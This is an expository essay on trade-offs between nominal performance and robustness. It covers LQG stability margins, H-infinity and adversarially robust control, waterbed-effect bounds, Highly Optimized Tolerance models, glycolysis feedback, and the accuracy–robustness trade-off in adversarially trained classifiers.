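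The guaranteed stability margins of a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) cover only errors that multiply the plant's response to its input. Zhang and Fu gave an example of an LQR loop with an arbitrarily small margin against a change inside the plant. They also proposed a more elaborate controller as a remedy, but Holmberg showed in *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators"* that it doesn't stabilise even the unchanged plant.

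### Doyle's counterexample

Most controllers can't measure the whole state, so LQG control adds a Kalman filter to estimate it. The filter runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and continually corrects the copy in proportion to the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. If the noise is random with known strength, the best controller applies the LQR gain to the best filter's state estimate, so an engineer can design the gain and the filter separately.

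The first serious applications of LQG control went badly. Safonov and Fan recount a classified study of an LQG controller for a Trident submarine, in which the submarine surfaced unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft was also disappointing, and the engineers modified the design using what they called common sense. Rosenbrock and McMorran had warned in 1971 that LQG theory did not account for the need for a stability margin when loop gains change, but few theorists pursued the problem.

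LQR's margins left open the hope that LQG controllers had guaranteed margins of their own. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, ended that hope with a counterexample, and the paper's entire abstract reads "There are none." The plant in his example has two states and one noisy measurement:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, v is measurement noise of intensity 1, and m is the actuator's gain, which the designer takes to be exactly 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Solving the two Riccati equations gives the controller u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark estimates, and a filter that corrects both estimates with the same gain d:

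f = 2 + √(4 + q), d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

The plant and the filter have four states between them, so the poles of the closed loop are the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial. The loop can be stable only if every coefficient of this polynomial is positive. The gain m affects just two of them, which gives the conditions

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

The second condition requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(df). If q and σ are both 60, each square root is 8, both gains are 10, and m must stay below 1.01. An actuator just over 1% stronger than modeled therefore makes the loop unstable. The first condition allows m to fall to 0.92, but the full stability test puts the lower limit at about 0.93. If the controller could measure both states, the same gain f = 10 would keep the loop stable for every m above 0.2.

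The margin shrinks toward zero as the weights q and σ grow. Doyle pointed out that engineers had often considered raising these weights a way to improve a loop's sensitivity. Lowering them hardly helps, because neither gain can fall below 4, which limits the upper margin to at most 1/16, or about 6%.

At very low frequencies L is −df/(1 + df), which is −100/101 when both gains are 10. This is 1/101 away from the critical point −1, so |S| is 101. It happens at low frequencies because of an unusual feature of the example. When w is constant and the states have settled, the first equation gives x₁ + x₂ = −w whatever u is, so steady control has no effect on the error that the cost penalises. The two equations together give x₁ = u, so the measurement contains no information about w either. Better control of slow changes would barely reduce the cost, so the optimal design leaves the loop weak at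 low frequencies.

Doyle's example proves that optimality doesn't guarantee any stability margin, so a designer who has minimised an LQG cost still has to check the margins of the resulting design. Many LQG controllers do have good margins, and the example doesn't prove that every accurate controller is fragile. The problem can also occur with stable plants. Doyle said that such counterexamples are easy to construct, though he didn't print one.

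As a remedy, he also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise. This works well for his plant if the fictitious noise enters only where the control does, in the second equation. With q = 1 and a noise intensity of one million, the loop then remains stable for gains from about half to six times the nominal value. With the original noise structure and the same numbers, it becomes unstable if the gain rises by more than about 0.02%. But a filter designed for the wrong noise estimates the state less accurately under the real noise, which reduces nominal performance somewhat.

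### Designing for the worst case

LQR and LQG are forms of H2 control, which minimises average cost under random noise. H-infinity control minimises the effect of the worst disturbance. Tedrake (2024) explains the difference in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* using a disturbance w and a performance output z, which combines the state and the control effort as the LQR cost does. The H2 norm measures the energy of z after a single impulse and corresponds to the expected LQR cost. The H-infinity norm is the largest ratio of the size of z to the size of w over all disturbances, where size is the square root of energy.

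A bound on this worst-case gain also protects against errors in the model. Suppose the difference between the plant and its model takes z as its input and feeds a signal back in as w. If the worst-case gain is γ and the gain of that difference is below 1/γ, the signal shrinks on every trip around the loop, so it can't build up. This is the small-gain theorem, which Safonov and Fan say most control theorists before 1975 regarded as an exotic tool for nonlinear systems.

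Tedrake also gives a practical argument for worst-case design. An engineer may be able to promise that a drone won't crash in gusts below 35 mph without knowing how likely each gust is. Critics of H-infinity design usually say it can be too cautious, because the worst case may be rare or even impossible. H2 design is usually criticized because a controller that does well on average may still do badly under a particular disturbance.

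The calculation treats control as a game in which the designer picks u and an adversary picks w. The cost is now

xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²wᵀw

which the designer tries to minimise and the adversary to maximise. The adversary pays γ² for each unit of disturbance energy. If γ is very large, disturbances cost so much that the adversary hardly uses them, and the solution is close to LQR. Lowering γ makes disturbances cheaper and forces the designer to guard against larger ones. Below some threshold, the Riccati equation has no suitable solution, which means that no controller can keep the worst-case gain that low. H-infinity design looks for the smallest γ that still works.

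The one-state example shows how the average cost rises as the controller is made more robust. Let ẋ = x + u + w with q = 3 and controllers of the form u = −kx. Solving the game gives k = [1 + √(1 + 3c)]/c, where c = 1 − 1/γ². The average cost under random noise of intensity 1 is (3 + k²)/(2(k − 1)), and the worst-case gain is √(3 + k²)/(k − 1).

| γ used in the design | Gain k | Average cost | Worst-case gain |
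|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (LQR) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 3.10 | 1.50 |
| 1.41 | 5.16 | 3.56 | 1.31 |
| 1.12 | 11.3 | 6.36 | 1.11 |

Reducing the worst-case gain from 1.73 to 1.50 raises the average cost by only 3%, while reducing it from 1.31 to 1.11 raises the average cost by 78%. The average cost grows without limit as the worst-case gain approaches 1, which no value of k achieves. The table therefore shows a trade-off in which no quantity is conserved.

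Mixed H2/H-infinity design picks a point on such a curve by minimising the average cost subject to a cap on the worst-case gain. A cap of about 1.5 would give the second row. For larger plants, the resulting controllers are often complicated to write down and compute, and the method provides no advance estimate of how much the cap will worsen average performance.

### The margin depends on the errors allowed

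Most control systems have several loops that affect one another. In *Structured Uncertainties*, Recht (2026) uses the example of an espresso machine, which may have one controller for water temperature and another for pressure. An engineer can tune each loop separately and find good margins in both, but a small error that couples them may make the whole system unstable.

With several loops, the complementary sensitivity T is a matrix. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it scales signals whose direction it leaves unchanged, and its largest singular value is the most it can amplify any signal. Recht describes a case in which the eigenvalues are ½ but the largest singular value is about 250. If the only possible error is one gain factor common to all channels, the smallest error that destabilises the system has size 1/½ = 2. If the error can be any matrix, the smallest one has size of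 about 1/250 = 0.004, so the margin is about 500 times smaller for the same plant and controller.

A matrix with these properties has ½ in both diagonal entries, 250 in the upper right corner and 0 in the lower left. The second channel drives the first with a gain of 250, but the first has no effect on the second, so there is no loop between them. If the real hardware leaks 0.4% of the first channel's signal into the second, the leak closes the loop. Because 250 × 0.004 = 1, a leak with the right sign brings the system to the edge of instability. An error in the common gain can't close the loop, because it creates no path from the first channel to the second.

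A NASA lecture uses a similar example, which it credits to the control theorist James Freudenberg. The plant is 1/s times a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 10 in the upper right corner, and each input has its own controller with a gain of 1. Each loop has an unlimited gain margin when tested alone, and the system stays stable even when both input gains change at once to any positive values. But it is no longer stable if each command to the first actuator also moves the second by a fifth as much in the opposite direction.

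Doyle's *Analysis of feedback systems with structured uncertainties* (1982) offered a general way to handle such cases. The designer states which parts of the system may be wrong and which may be coupled, then looks for the smallest error of that form that destabilises the loop. The structured singular value, μ, is one divided by the size of this error. In Recht's example, μ is ½ for a common gain error and 250 for arbitrary coupling, and other assumptions give values in between. Recht adds that engineers can't always compute μ exactly.

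The choice of perturbation set therefore matters as much for a controller as for a classifier. A wider set protects against more errors, but it may include some that the hardware could never produce, and protecting against those can reduce performance for no benefit.

### How much nominal performance robustness costs

*Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* had proved that a trade-off exists in control, but didn't express its size in terms of the plant's properties. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set out to do this in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, borrowing adversarial training from machine learning. In their model, time runs in steps, and random noise and an adversary both push on the plant. The adversary can react to everything that has happened so far, but the average squared size of its pushes can't exceed a budget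 ε.

A controller K can be judged by three costs. The nominal cost NC(K) is the average quadratic cost when only random noise acts, and the LQG controller minimises it. The robust cost RC(K) is the cost under an adversary's worst attack when there is no random noise, and minimising it is the H-infinity problem. The adversarial cost AC(K) includes both noise and attack. It is the cost under the worst attack for each run of the noise, averaged over the noise. A controller that minimises AC is the counterpart of an adversarially trained classifier. When the controller measures the full state, the worst attack has an exact formula, unlike the worst attack on a neural network.

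To find this controller, Lee and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a penalty of γ² per unit of attack energy, as in the game above. Their algorithm adjusts γ until the adversary's best attack uses exactly the budget. A larger budget gives a smaller γ and a more cautious controller. Unlike the ordinary LQR controller, this one also depends on how strong the random noise is.

Write K⋆ for the nominal controller and Kγ for the robust one. The price of robustness is NC(Kγ) − NC(K⋆), the extra average cost when no adversary turns up. For controllers that measure the full state, the bounds have the simplified form

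lower bound: a constant × σ²η²/γ⁴

upper bound: a constant × σ²/(γ⁴ν)

where σ² is now the variance of the random noise, and ν and η describe the plant. The constants hide further properties of the plant and the weights, and each bound holds only if γ is large enough.

For large γ, the extra cost scales as 1/γ⁴ because the nominal cost is flat near its minimum. The robust gain differs from the nominal one by an amount proportional to 1/γ², and the extra cost grows as the square of that difference. A small amount of robustness therefore adds very little to the nominal cost. In the one-state example, raising γ from 10 to 20 reduces the extra cost about sixteenfold.

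The quantity ν measures how well the actuators can move the plant in the direction that is hardest to control. It is the smallest singular value of the controllability gramian, a matrix that adds up the effects of inputs over several time steps. If some combination of states barely responds to control, ν is small and the upper bound is high. The quantity η measures how far disturbances can push the plant in the most exposed direction while the nominal controller is running. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call the matrix used to compute η a "disturbability gramian" in an earlier paper, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*. If disturbances can push the plant far, making the controller robust must reduce performance by at least a certain amount.

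These results are more useful as general advice than for predicting numbers. A plant that is easy to control in every direction loses little nominal performance when its controller is made robust, but a high upper bound doesn't show that the loss is large. Lee and colleagues proved the bounds for a fixed γ and only conjecture that they behave similarly for a fixed budget. They also studied state estimation, where the corresponding property is how well the sensors reveal the state. For a plant with one state and one sensor, the lower bound followed the true gap closely, while the upper bound was several orders of magnitude above it.

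### Trade-off curves and the inverted pendulum

Lee and colleagues tested whether controllability matters as the bounds suggest by simulating a plant with a position and a velocity. The control changes only the velocity, and at each step the position moves by ρ times the velocity. They varied ρ from 0.15 to 1. Over two time steps, lowering ρ from 1 to 0.15 reduces ν from 0.38 to 0.011, which makes the factor 1/ν in the upper bound 34 times larger.

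For several values of ρ, they designed controllers for adversarial budgets from 0 to 0.1 and plotted each one's nominal cost against its cost under a budget of 0.1. As ρ fell, the curves moved up and became wider, so the controllers did worse overall and making them robust raised their nominal cost by more. When the controller also had to estimate the state from a noisy position sensor, poor control and poor sensing made each other's effects worse.

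Their second plant was an inverted pendulum, a pole on a cart, with a camera that tracks a single point on the pole. It is similar to Leong and Doyle's stick, which becomes harder to balance when the person looks lower down. The pole had length 1 and a tenth of the cart's mass, and the budget ranged from 0 to 0.125. Lowering the tracked point made the trade-off more severe.

They then tested three controllers in a simulation of the pendulum's full nonlinear motion: the ordinary LQG controller, the adversarially robust controller with a budget of 0.015, and a mixed H2/H-infinity controller with its worst-case gain capped at 20. The camera tracked a point at a height of 0.85, 0.9 or 0.95. There was no adversary, and the only disturbance was random input noise with a standard deviation of 0.002. The robust controller had a much lower cost than LQG at all three heights, with the largest gap at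 0.85. The mixed controller did about as well as the robust one.

This result is consistent with the bounds, because they compare controllers on the model they were designed for. LQG was optimal for a linear model with 0.04-second time steps, while the simulated pendulum was nonlinear and moved continuously. Designing the robust controller to withstand an imaginary adversary also protected it against this mismatch. When the model is wrong, a more robust controller can perform better even under ordinary noise.

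Lee and colleagues found a milder version of this in 2022 with a linear model of a Boeing 747. Under purely random noise with a mean of zero, the H2 controller did best, as it must in theory, and the adversarially robust controller came close. When the mean of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the adversarially robust controller beat the H2, H-infinity and mixed designs. It also did best against the adversary it was designed for, which had a budget of 0.5.

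### Recht's case for engineering judgement

Recht is more sceptical in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), a post for his graduate course on feedback and learning. He calls LQR's gain margins something of a mathematical illusion, because they disappear once the controller has to estimate the state. Most larger problems also can't be solved exactly, so an engineer who uses an approximation can't be sure which problem it solves. In an earlier post, Recht noted that optimal control needs a well-specified plant, while the simple controllers common in industry work on rather poorly specified ones.

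More broadly, he objects to treating a cost function as a full description of what an engineer wants. He argues that a design meant only to minimise cost will achieve a low cost but be fragile, because nothing left out of the cost function affects the optimisation. He grants that Q and R are easier to adjust than dozens of separate gains, and that robust control can include some of the missing concerns. But robust control is difficult and few universities teach it. In his view, real robustness comes mainly from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot projects.

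The early LQG studies support him, since simulations and flight engineers exposed problems that the theory had missed. But Doyle's two-page calculation explained how such failures could happen, and later theory let engineers measure margins before building anything. Lee and colleagues' results also depend on choices that optimisation does not determine, such as the adversary's budget and where it can perturb the system. Choosing the perturbation set takes expertise, but engineers can then calculate how much precision they lose as a result.

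Recht recommends learning the mathematics, even for people whose systems are too complicated for it. In *Structured Uncertainties*, he warns engineers not to expect a robustness problem in a simple linear example to disappear in a harder nonlinear one.

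## Does the conservation law hold beyond linear feedback loops?

Bode's integral applies to linear controllers, but many real controllers are nonlinear. A thermostat switches a heater fully on or off, and a flight computer rounds its measurements and caps its commands. The contour proof doesn't apply to these loops because they have no transfer function to integrate. A weaker form of the waterbed effect still holds, because no controller can react to a disturbance before detecting some sign of it.

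### Entropy in place of the contour integral

*Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels* (Martins and Dahleh, 2008) measures disturbances by their differential entropy, which describes how widely a random signal's values spread. Halving the standard deviation of Gaussian noise lowers its entropy by one bit.

Let time run in steps, and let the disturbance w be white noise, so that its value at each step is independent of the past. At step k the plant receives e(k) = w(k) + u(k), where u(k) is the controller's command. The controller computed u(k) from earlier measurements, so for anyone who knows the past, u(k) is a fixed number. Adding a fixed number to a random one shifts its distribution but doesn't narrow it. Given the past, e(k) is therefore at least as random as w(k). Summing over all steps gives

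entropy rate of e ≥ entropy rate of w

where the entropy rate is the entropy per time step. Feedback can move randomness from one time or frequency to another, but it can't remove any. The argument never uses linearity. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, note that the inequality holds even for nonlinear plants, as long as the loop contains a delay of at least one step.

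Getting back to frequencies takes more assumptions. Martins and Dahleh (2005), in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, assume a linear plant, a stable loop and signals whose statistics have settled down. They define S(ω) as the square root of the error's power at frequency ω divided by the disturbance's power there, which equals the usual |S| when the controller is linear. Then

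(1/2π) ∫ log₂ S(ω) dω ≥ Σ max(0, log₂|λᵢ|)

where the integral runs from −π to π and each λᵢ is the factor by which one of the plant's natural motions grows per step. For a stable plant the right side is zero.

This inequality is a theorem, but it is no longer a conservation law, because the total can differ between controllers. It gives a lower bound on the total, which ordinary linear designs already reach. A nonlinear controller can therefore amplify more than a linear one for the same suppression, but not less. S(ω) may also change with the disturbance, so the inequality limits what the controller does to each kind of disturbance separately.

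Advance warning of a disturbance reduces the lower bound. Suppose a remote sensor reports on the disturbance before it reaches the plant, over a channel that carries C bits per step. Martins and colleagues show that for Gaussian disturbances the lower bound falls by C, and they construct a scheme that attains the new bound. With a stable plant and one bit per step, a controller can halve the disturbance at every frequency at once. Vision and hearing give animals this kind of preview. A driver who sees a hill ahead has the same advantage over a cruise control that responds only to the change in speed.

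A narrow channel inside the loop adds a further limit. If the plant's measurements reach the controller at no more than C bits per step, the 2005 paper proves that the total suppression, averaged over frequency in bits, is at most

C − Σ max(0, log₂|λᵢ|).

Stabilizing a plant whose error doubles every step takes one bit per step. A channel that carries 1.5 bits per step leaves half a bit for suppressing disturbances. Tenfold suppression takes 3.3 bits, so the controller can achieve it over at most 15% of the frequency range. Accepting more amplification at other frequencies doesn't raise this limit, although it would allow more suppression if Bode's integral were the only constraint.

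*The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) analyses a linear controller that uses time delays to cancel disturbances that nearly repeat with a known period. The controller appears to avoid the waterbed effect because its log-sensitivity integral is negative and becomes more negative as the suppression bands widen. However, it also has a direct path without delay, so the loop gain rolls off only as K/s. Muramatsu's result equals the −πK/2 expected for such loops. Extra lags in real hardware remove this exception. The digital version responds to a sample within the same time step, a case the entropy argument excludes. Even in the ideal loop, Muramatsu finds that poorly chosen settings amplify disturbances at some frequencies.

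### A waterbed in adaptive control

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while the plant is running. It usually does this according to the error e between the plant's response and the desired response, which is simulated by a reference model. *Adaptive Systems with Closed–loop Reference Models* (Gibson, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2012) studies a variant in which the model also moves towards the plant, at a rate set by a gain ℓ. This makes e shrink faster, but partly because the model has moved. The user cares about the plant's distance from the original model, which is not adjusted towards the plant.

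Their bound on the total squared e falls as 1/(σ + ℓ), where σ is the decay rate of the original model. Their bound on the true tracking error contains a term that grows as √(ℓ/σ), so quadrupling ℓ doubles that term. They call this trade-off a water-bed effect.

Both results are only upper bounds, so the direct evidence comes from a simulation of a plant with one state and one unknown parameter. A bad choice of ℓ and learning rate made the control input change more abruptly, while a good choice made it smoother than the standard design with ℓ = 0. Both errors eventually go to zero for any ℓ. The waterbed effect here is a tuning problem, and no total is conserved.

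### The forest that is ready for the wrong fire

Doyle has also proposed a much broader thesis, often summarised as "robust yet fragile". Carlson and Doyle (1998) argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that design and evolution produce systems that handle the disturbances they were built for and are hypersensitive to others. Their example is a forest on a 32 × 32 grid. Each cell holds a tree or is empty, and a spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold a tree after one spark.

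If trees are planted at random, the yield peaks near the density at which they first join into one cluster spanning the grid, and falls towards zero at higher densities. Carlson and Doyle instead made sparks much more likely in one corner and added trees one at a time, always at the site that raised the expected yield most. This produced yields above 0.9. The algorithm left rows of empty cells as firebreaks, with small patches of trees where sparks were common and large ones where they were rare. Such a forest does badly if the pattern of sparks changes, and a single tree growing in a firebreak lets a fire through.

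*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves a continuous version of the model. In two dimensions, the best patch area is proportional to the density of sparks raised to the power −2/3. For example, suppose a forest is 10 km square, with firebreaks 7 m wide and 125 times as many sparks in the eastern half as in the western half. The best layout then has about 100 patches of 0.5 km² in the east and 4 of 12.5 km² in the west. The table compares this layout with one of equal patches, each about 0.8 km². The yield is the share of the forest left after subtracting the firebreaks and the expected loss from one fire.

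| Layout | Sparks as expected | Sparks spread evenly | East and west swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the expected sparks | 98.2% | 92.3% | 86.4% |
| Equal patches | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The tuned layout is the best possible for the expected sparks, but it loses up to 12 percentage points of yield when the sparks land elsewhere. Equal patches lose the same area wherever the spark lands, so they are fully protected against such changes, and their nominal yield is only 0.6 points lower. The model therefore has a trade-off between precision and robustness, but the gain in one needn't be similar in size to the loss in the other.

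Newman and colleagues found something similar when they designed forests to avoid very large fires, with the spark pattern unchanged. On a 128 × 128 grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 for a moderately cautious design and to 0.888 for a very cautious one, and fires that destroy everything disappeared. They conjectured that cautious designs would also be more robust to misplaced sparks, but didn't test this. They warned that the loss of yield could be larger in other models.

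The formula for patch size is a mathematical result about an idealised forest. Carlson and Doyle extend their thesis by analogy to highways, power grids, computer networks and organisms, but say that their model isn't meant to represent any specific system realistically. The internet seems to fit the thesis, since it can withstand the loss of a router but not certain software bugs. But finding that a system is robust in one respect and fragile in another doesn't show that the robustness causes the fragility. The same limit applies to tests such as *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008), which measured which parts of three cell-cycle models were sensitive to disturbance. Such measurements can locate fragile mechanisms without showing why they are fragile.

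### Glycolysis

*Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, 2011) gives a biological example with an integral bound. Glycolysis is the process by which cells break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. It uses two ATP molecules in its early steps and produces four later. ATP also inhibits PFK, an enzyme in the early steps, and this inhibition acts as a feedback controller. The disturbance is a change in the cell's demand for ATP.

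When ATP runs low, PFK speeds up, which at first consumes even more ATP. This wrong-way response gives the plant a zero in the right half-plane, at z = k/q in the model. Here k is the rate of the later reactions, and q measures how much ATP the early reactions consume (q = 1 for glycolysis). Without the feedback, the model also has an unstable pole p. Freudenberg and Looze's weighted integral therefore applies, and the peak of |S| must be at least |z + p|/|z − p|.

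With k = 1 and no other feedback, the model's equations give a peak of at least 2.4 for any linear controller acting on PFK. Raising k to 3 lowers this bound to 1.5, but the cell then has to make more of the enzyme or a better version of it. Real cells have a second feedback, in which ATP also inhibits a later enzyme. Adding it at a strength of 1 lowers the bound from 2.4 to 1.6 at k = 1, but requires a more complex enzyme. A cell can gain robustness by using more resources, whereas changing the controller on PFK only changes how the amplification is distributed.

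The model may also explain why glycolysis sometimes oscillates. With simple feedback of strength h on PFK alone, a lasting change in demand shifts the ATP level by 1/(h − 1) times the change. Stronger feedback reduces the shift, but the system is stable only while h − 1 is less than k. The shift therefore cannot be smaller than 1/k times the change, and glycolysis begins to oscillate when h reaches the stability limit. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the oscillations are a side effect of the trade-off and serve no purpose of their own.

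To test this, they grew yeast in ethanol, which lowers the levels of the later enzymes and so should lower k. They starved the cells briefly and then switched them to glucose without oxygen. Some of the ethanol-grown cells showed a fluctuating signal before settling down, while cells grown in glucose didn't. No single cell kept oscillating under any condition they tried. These results fit the model qualitatively, but they don't test the integral, since nobody measured |S| in a cell.

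The bound is a theorem about the linearised model, and it holds however complicated the linear controller is. The values of z and p depend on assumptions about the enzymes. Feedback through other molecules can relax the limits, with some loss of efficiency. Chandra and colleagues say that similar limits exist for nonlinear systems, but that many questions remain open.

### What a classifier lacks

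An image classifier's answer doesn't change the picture it is given, so there is no feedback loop and therefore no L or S. The entropy inequality doesn't apply either, because it relies on the controller having to act before it can measure the latest disturbance, and a classifier receives the whole perturbed picture before it answers. The classifier's task is difficult because it sees only the sum of the picture and the perturbation and has to tell them apart.

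Pictures have spatial frequencies, low for broad shapes and high for fine texture, and researchers can measure a network's sensitivity to changes at each one. But no known theorem fixes the total sensitivity. A classifier that labels every picture "panda" has a total of zero, while any classifier that distinguishes pictures must be sensitive to some change. A conservation law about sensitivity alone therefore can't hold for all classifiers. A proof that robustness reduces accuracy has to take the data into account, in particular which features of a picture predict its label and which of those an attacker can change within the perturbation set.

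## Why can robustness cost a classifier accuracy on ordinary inputs?

An attacker may be able to reverse some of the evidence that predicts a label. A classifier that uses this evidence does well on ordinary inputs but fails under attack. Ignoring the evidence avoids this failure but lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task simple enough to show the size of this trade-off.

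Each example in the task has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a list of features, the numbers that describe the input. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are only weakly correlated with y. Each equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small positive number. As an example, let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03.

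### One strong clue and many weak ones

A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. The average is 0.03y plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. When x₁ and the average disagree, the average is nearly always correct. x₁ gives odds of 19 to 1 for the label it indicates, while the weak features together typically give odds of about 66 million to 1 for theirs. Training for clean accuracy therefore favours classifiers that rely on the weak features.

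Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, which is 0.06 here. That is tiny compared with the noise and too small to flip x₁, which is always 1 or −1. But subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then have the same distribution as under the opposite label, so no classifier can detect the change from them alone. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%, while the classifier that uses only x₁ still scores 95%.

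Adversarial training finds this second classifier. Under attack, each weak feature points toward the wrong answer on average, so training lowers the loss by reducing that feature's weight to zero. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, assuming slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d). Ordinary training gave more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training removed all the weak features, and clean and robust accuracy were both p.

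### Why 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy

The two classifiers above are extremes, but a short proof shows that no classifier, linear or not, can do well on both accuracy and robustness. x₁ and the weak features indicate either the same label or different ones. Let A be the probability that the classifier outputs the opposite label when they agree, and B the probability that it outputs the label indicated by x₁ when they disagree.

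Without an attack, the weak features point to the true label. The classifier errs if x₁ is right and it answers against both, or if x₁ is wrong and it sides with x₁:

clean error = pA + (1 − p)B.

Under the attack, the weak features point to the wrong label. The classifier is then right if x₁ is right and it sides with x₁, or if x₁ is wrong too and it answers against both:

accuracy under this attack = pB + (1 − p)A.

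Siding with x₁ is thus the main way to be right under attack, and it is also a source of clean errors. Because p is at least 1/2, the second expression is never more than p/(1 − p) times the first. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − t therefore has a robust accuracy of at most

t · p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which the classifier based on x₁ achieves. Each percentage point of clean accuracy beyond 95% therefore lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier that chooses randomly between using x₁ and using the average comes very close to this limit, so the trade-off curve is almost a straight line.

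The trade-off depends on the assumption that the only feature the attacker can't reverse is an imperfect predictor of the label. If p were 1, x₁ alone would give perfect accuracy with or without an attack. The size of the perturbation set also matters. With ε = η/2, the averaging classifier would still be right about 93% of the time under attack.

More data wouldn't remove the trade-off, because the proof holds even if the classifier's designer knows the exact probabilities. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes the construction as a conflict for linear classifiers, but the proof doesn't use linearity, so the same bound applies to more flexible models.

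Photographs may not resemble this task, but Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small experiment, where they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. With few enough pixels, ordinary training produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training had.

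### Errors near the decision boundary

The construction of Tsipras and colleagues separates features into reversible and irreversible ones, which is hard to do for most data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start instead from the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's answer changes. They split the robust error, which is one minus the robust accuracy, into two parts:

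robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. For the averaging classifier above, nearly all of the robust error is boundary error.

This split holds for every classifier and data set, so it can't by itself imply a trade-off. If the two classes lie far apart, a boundary through the gap makes both parts zero. A trade-off occurs only when an accurate boundary must pass close to many inputs.

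Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%. The result depends on labels that alternate at the same scale as the perturbations, not on a shortage of data, since neither classifier is learned from a sample.

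The split also suggests a way to train. Counting errors gives a function made of flat steps, which gradient-based training can't use, so Zhang and colleagues replace both parts with a smoother loss φ. Let f(X) be a score whose sign is the classifier's answer, and let X′ range over the allowed perturbations of X. Their method, TRADES, minimises

E[ φ(f(X)·Y) + max over X′ of φ(f(X)·f(X′)/λ) ].

The first term is large when the classifier's answer on the original input differs from the label Y. The second is large when some perturbation changes that answer. Standard adversarial training has only one term, which compares the answer on the perturbed input with the label. The second term in TRADES doesn't involve the label, so training can also use unlabelled pictures for that term.

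Zhang and colleagues prove that a sum of this kind, with its first term suitably rescaled, is an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also show that no bound of this form could be tighter across all data distributions. For a neural network, they approximate the maximum with repeated gradient steps, as Mądry and colleagues do. The search must start from a slightly altered copy of the picture, because the two answers are identical on the original and the gradient there is zero.

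λ sets the balance between the two terms. When λ is very large, the second term hardly depends on the classifier, and in the striped example the best classifier follows the stripes. When λ is close to zero, any disagreement incurs a very large penalty, and the best classifier labels every input positive. Values in between give intermediate classifiers. In the version for neural networks, 1/λ multiplies the second term. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%. More recent robust networks come closer to the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained ones, though *VanillaBench* (2026) still reports a substantial gap.

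If training found the exact minimum for each λ, no other classifier could improve one of the two terms without worsening the other. But training only approximates the minimum, and the terms are only proxies for the two errors. Better training might therefore improve on the networks' trade-off curve, whereas no classifier can beat the bound of Tsipras and colleagues on their task.

### Small islands in the data

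A milder form of the problem with striped labels can arise in real data whenever small regions have a different best answer from their surroundings. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) analyses this case. Suppose that positive labels are more common than negative ones across some region, except on a narrow island of width h, where negative ones are slightly more common. The best classifier for clean inputs answers "negative" on the island. If a robust classifier does the same, every input within the attack radius r of the island's edges becomes vulnerable, which adds error under attack in proportion to r. If it instead answers "positive" throughout, it loses clean accuracy in proportion to the island's width times the size of the negative majority there.

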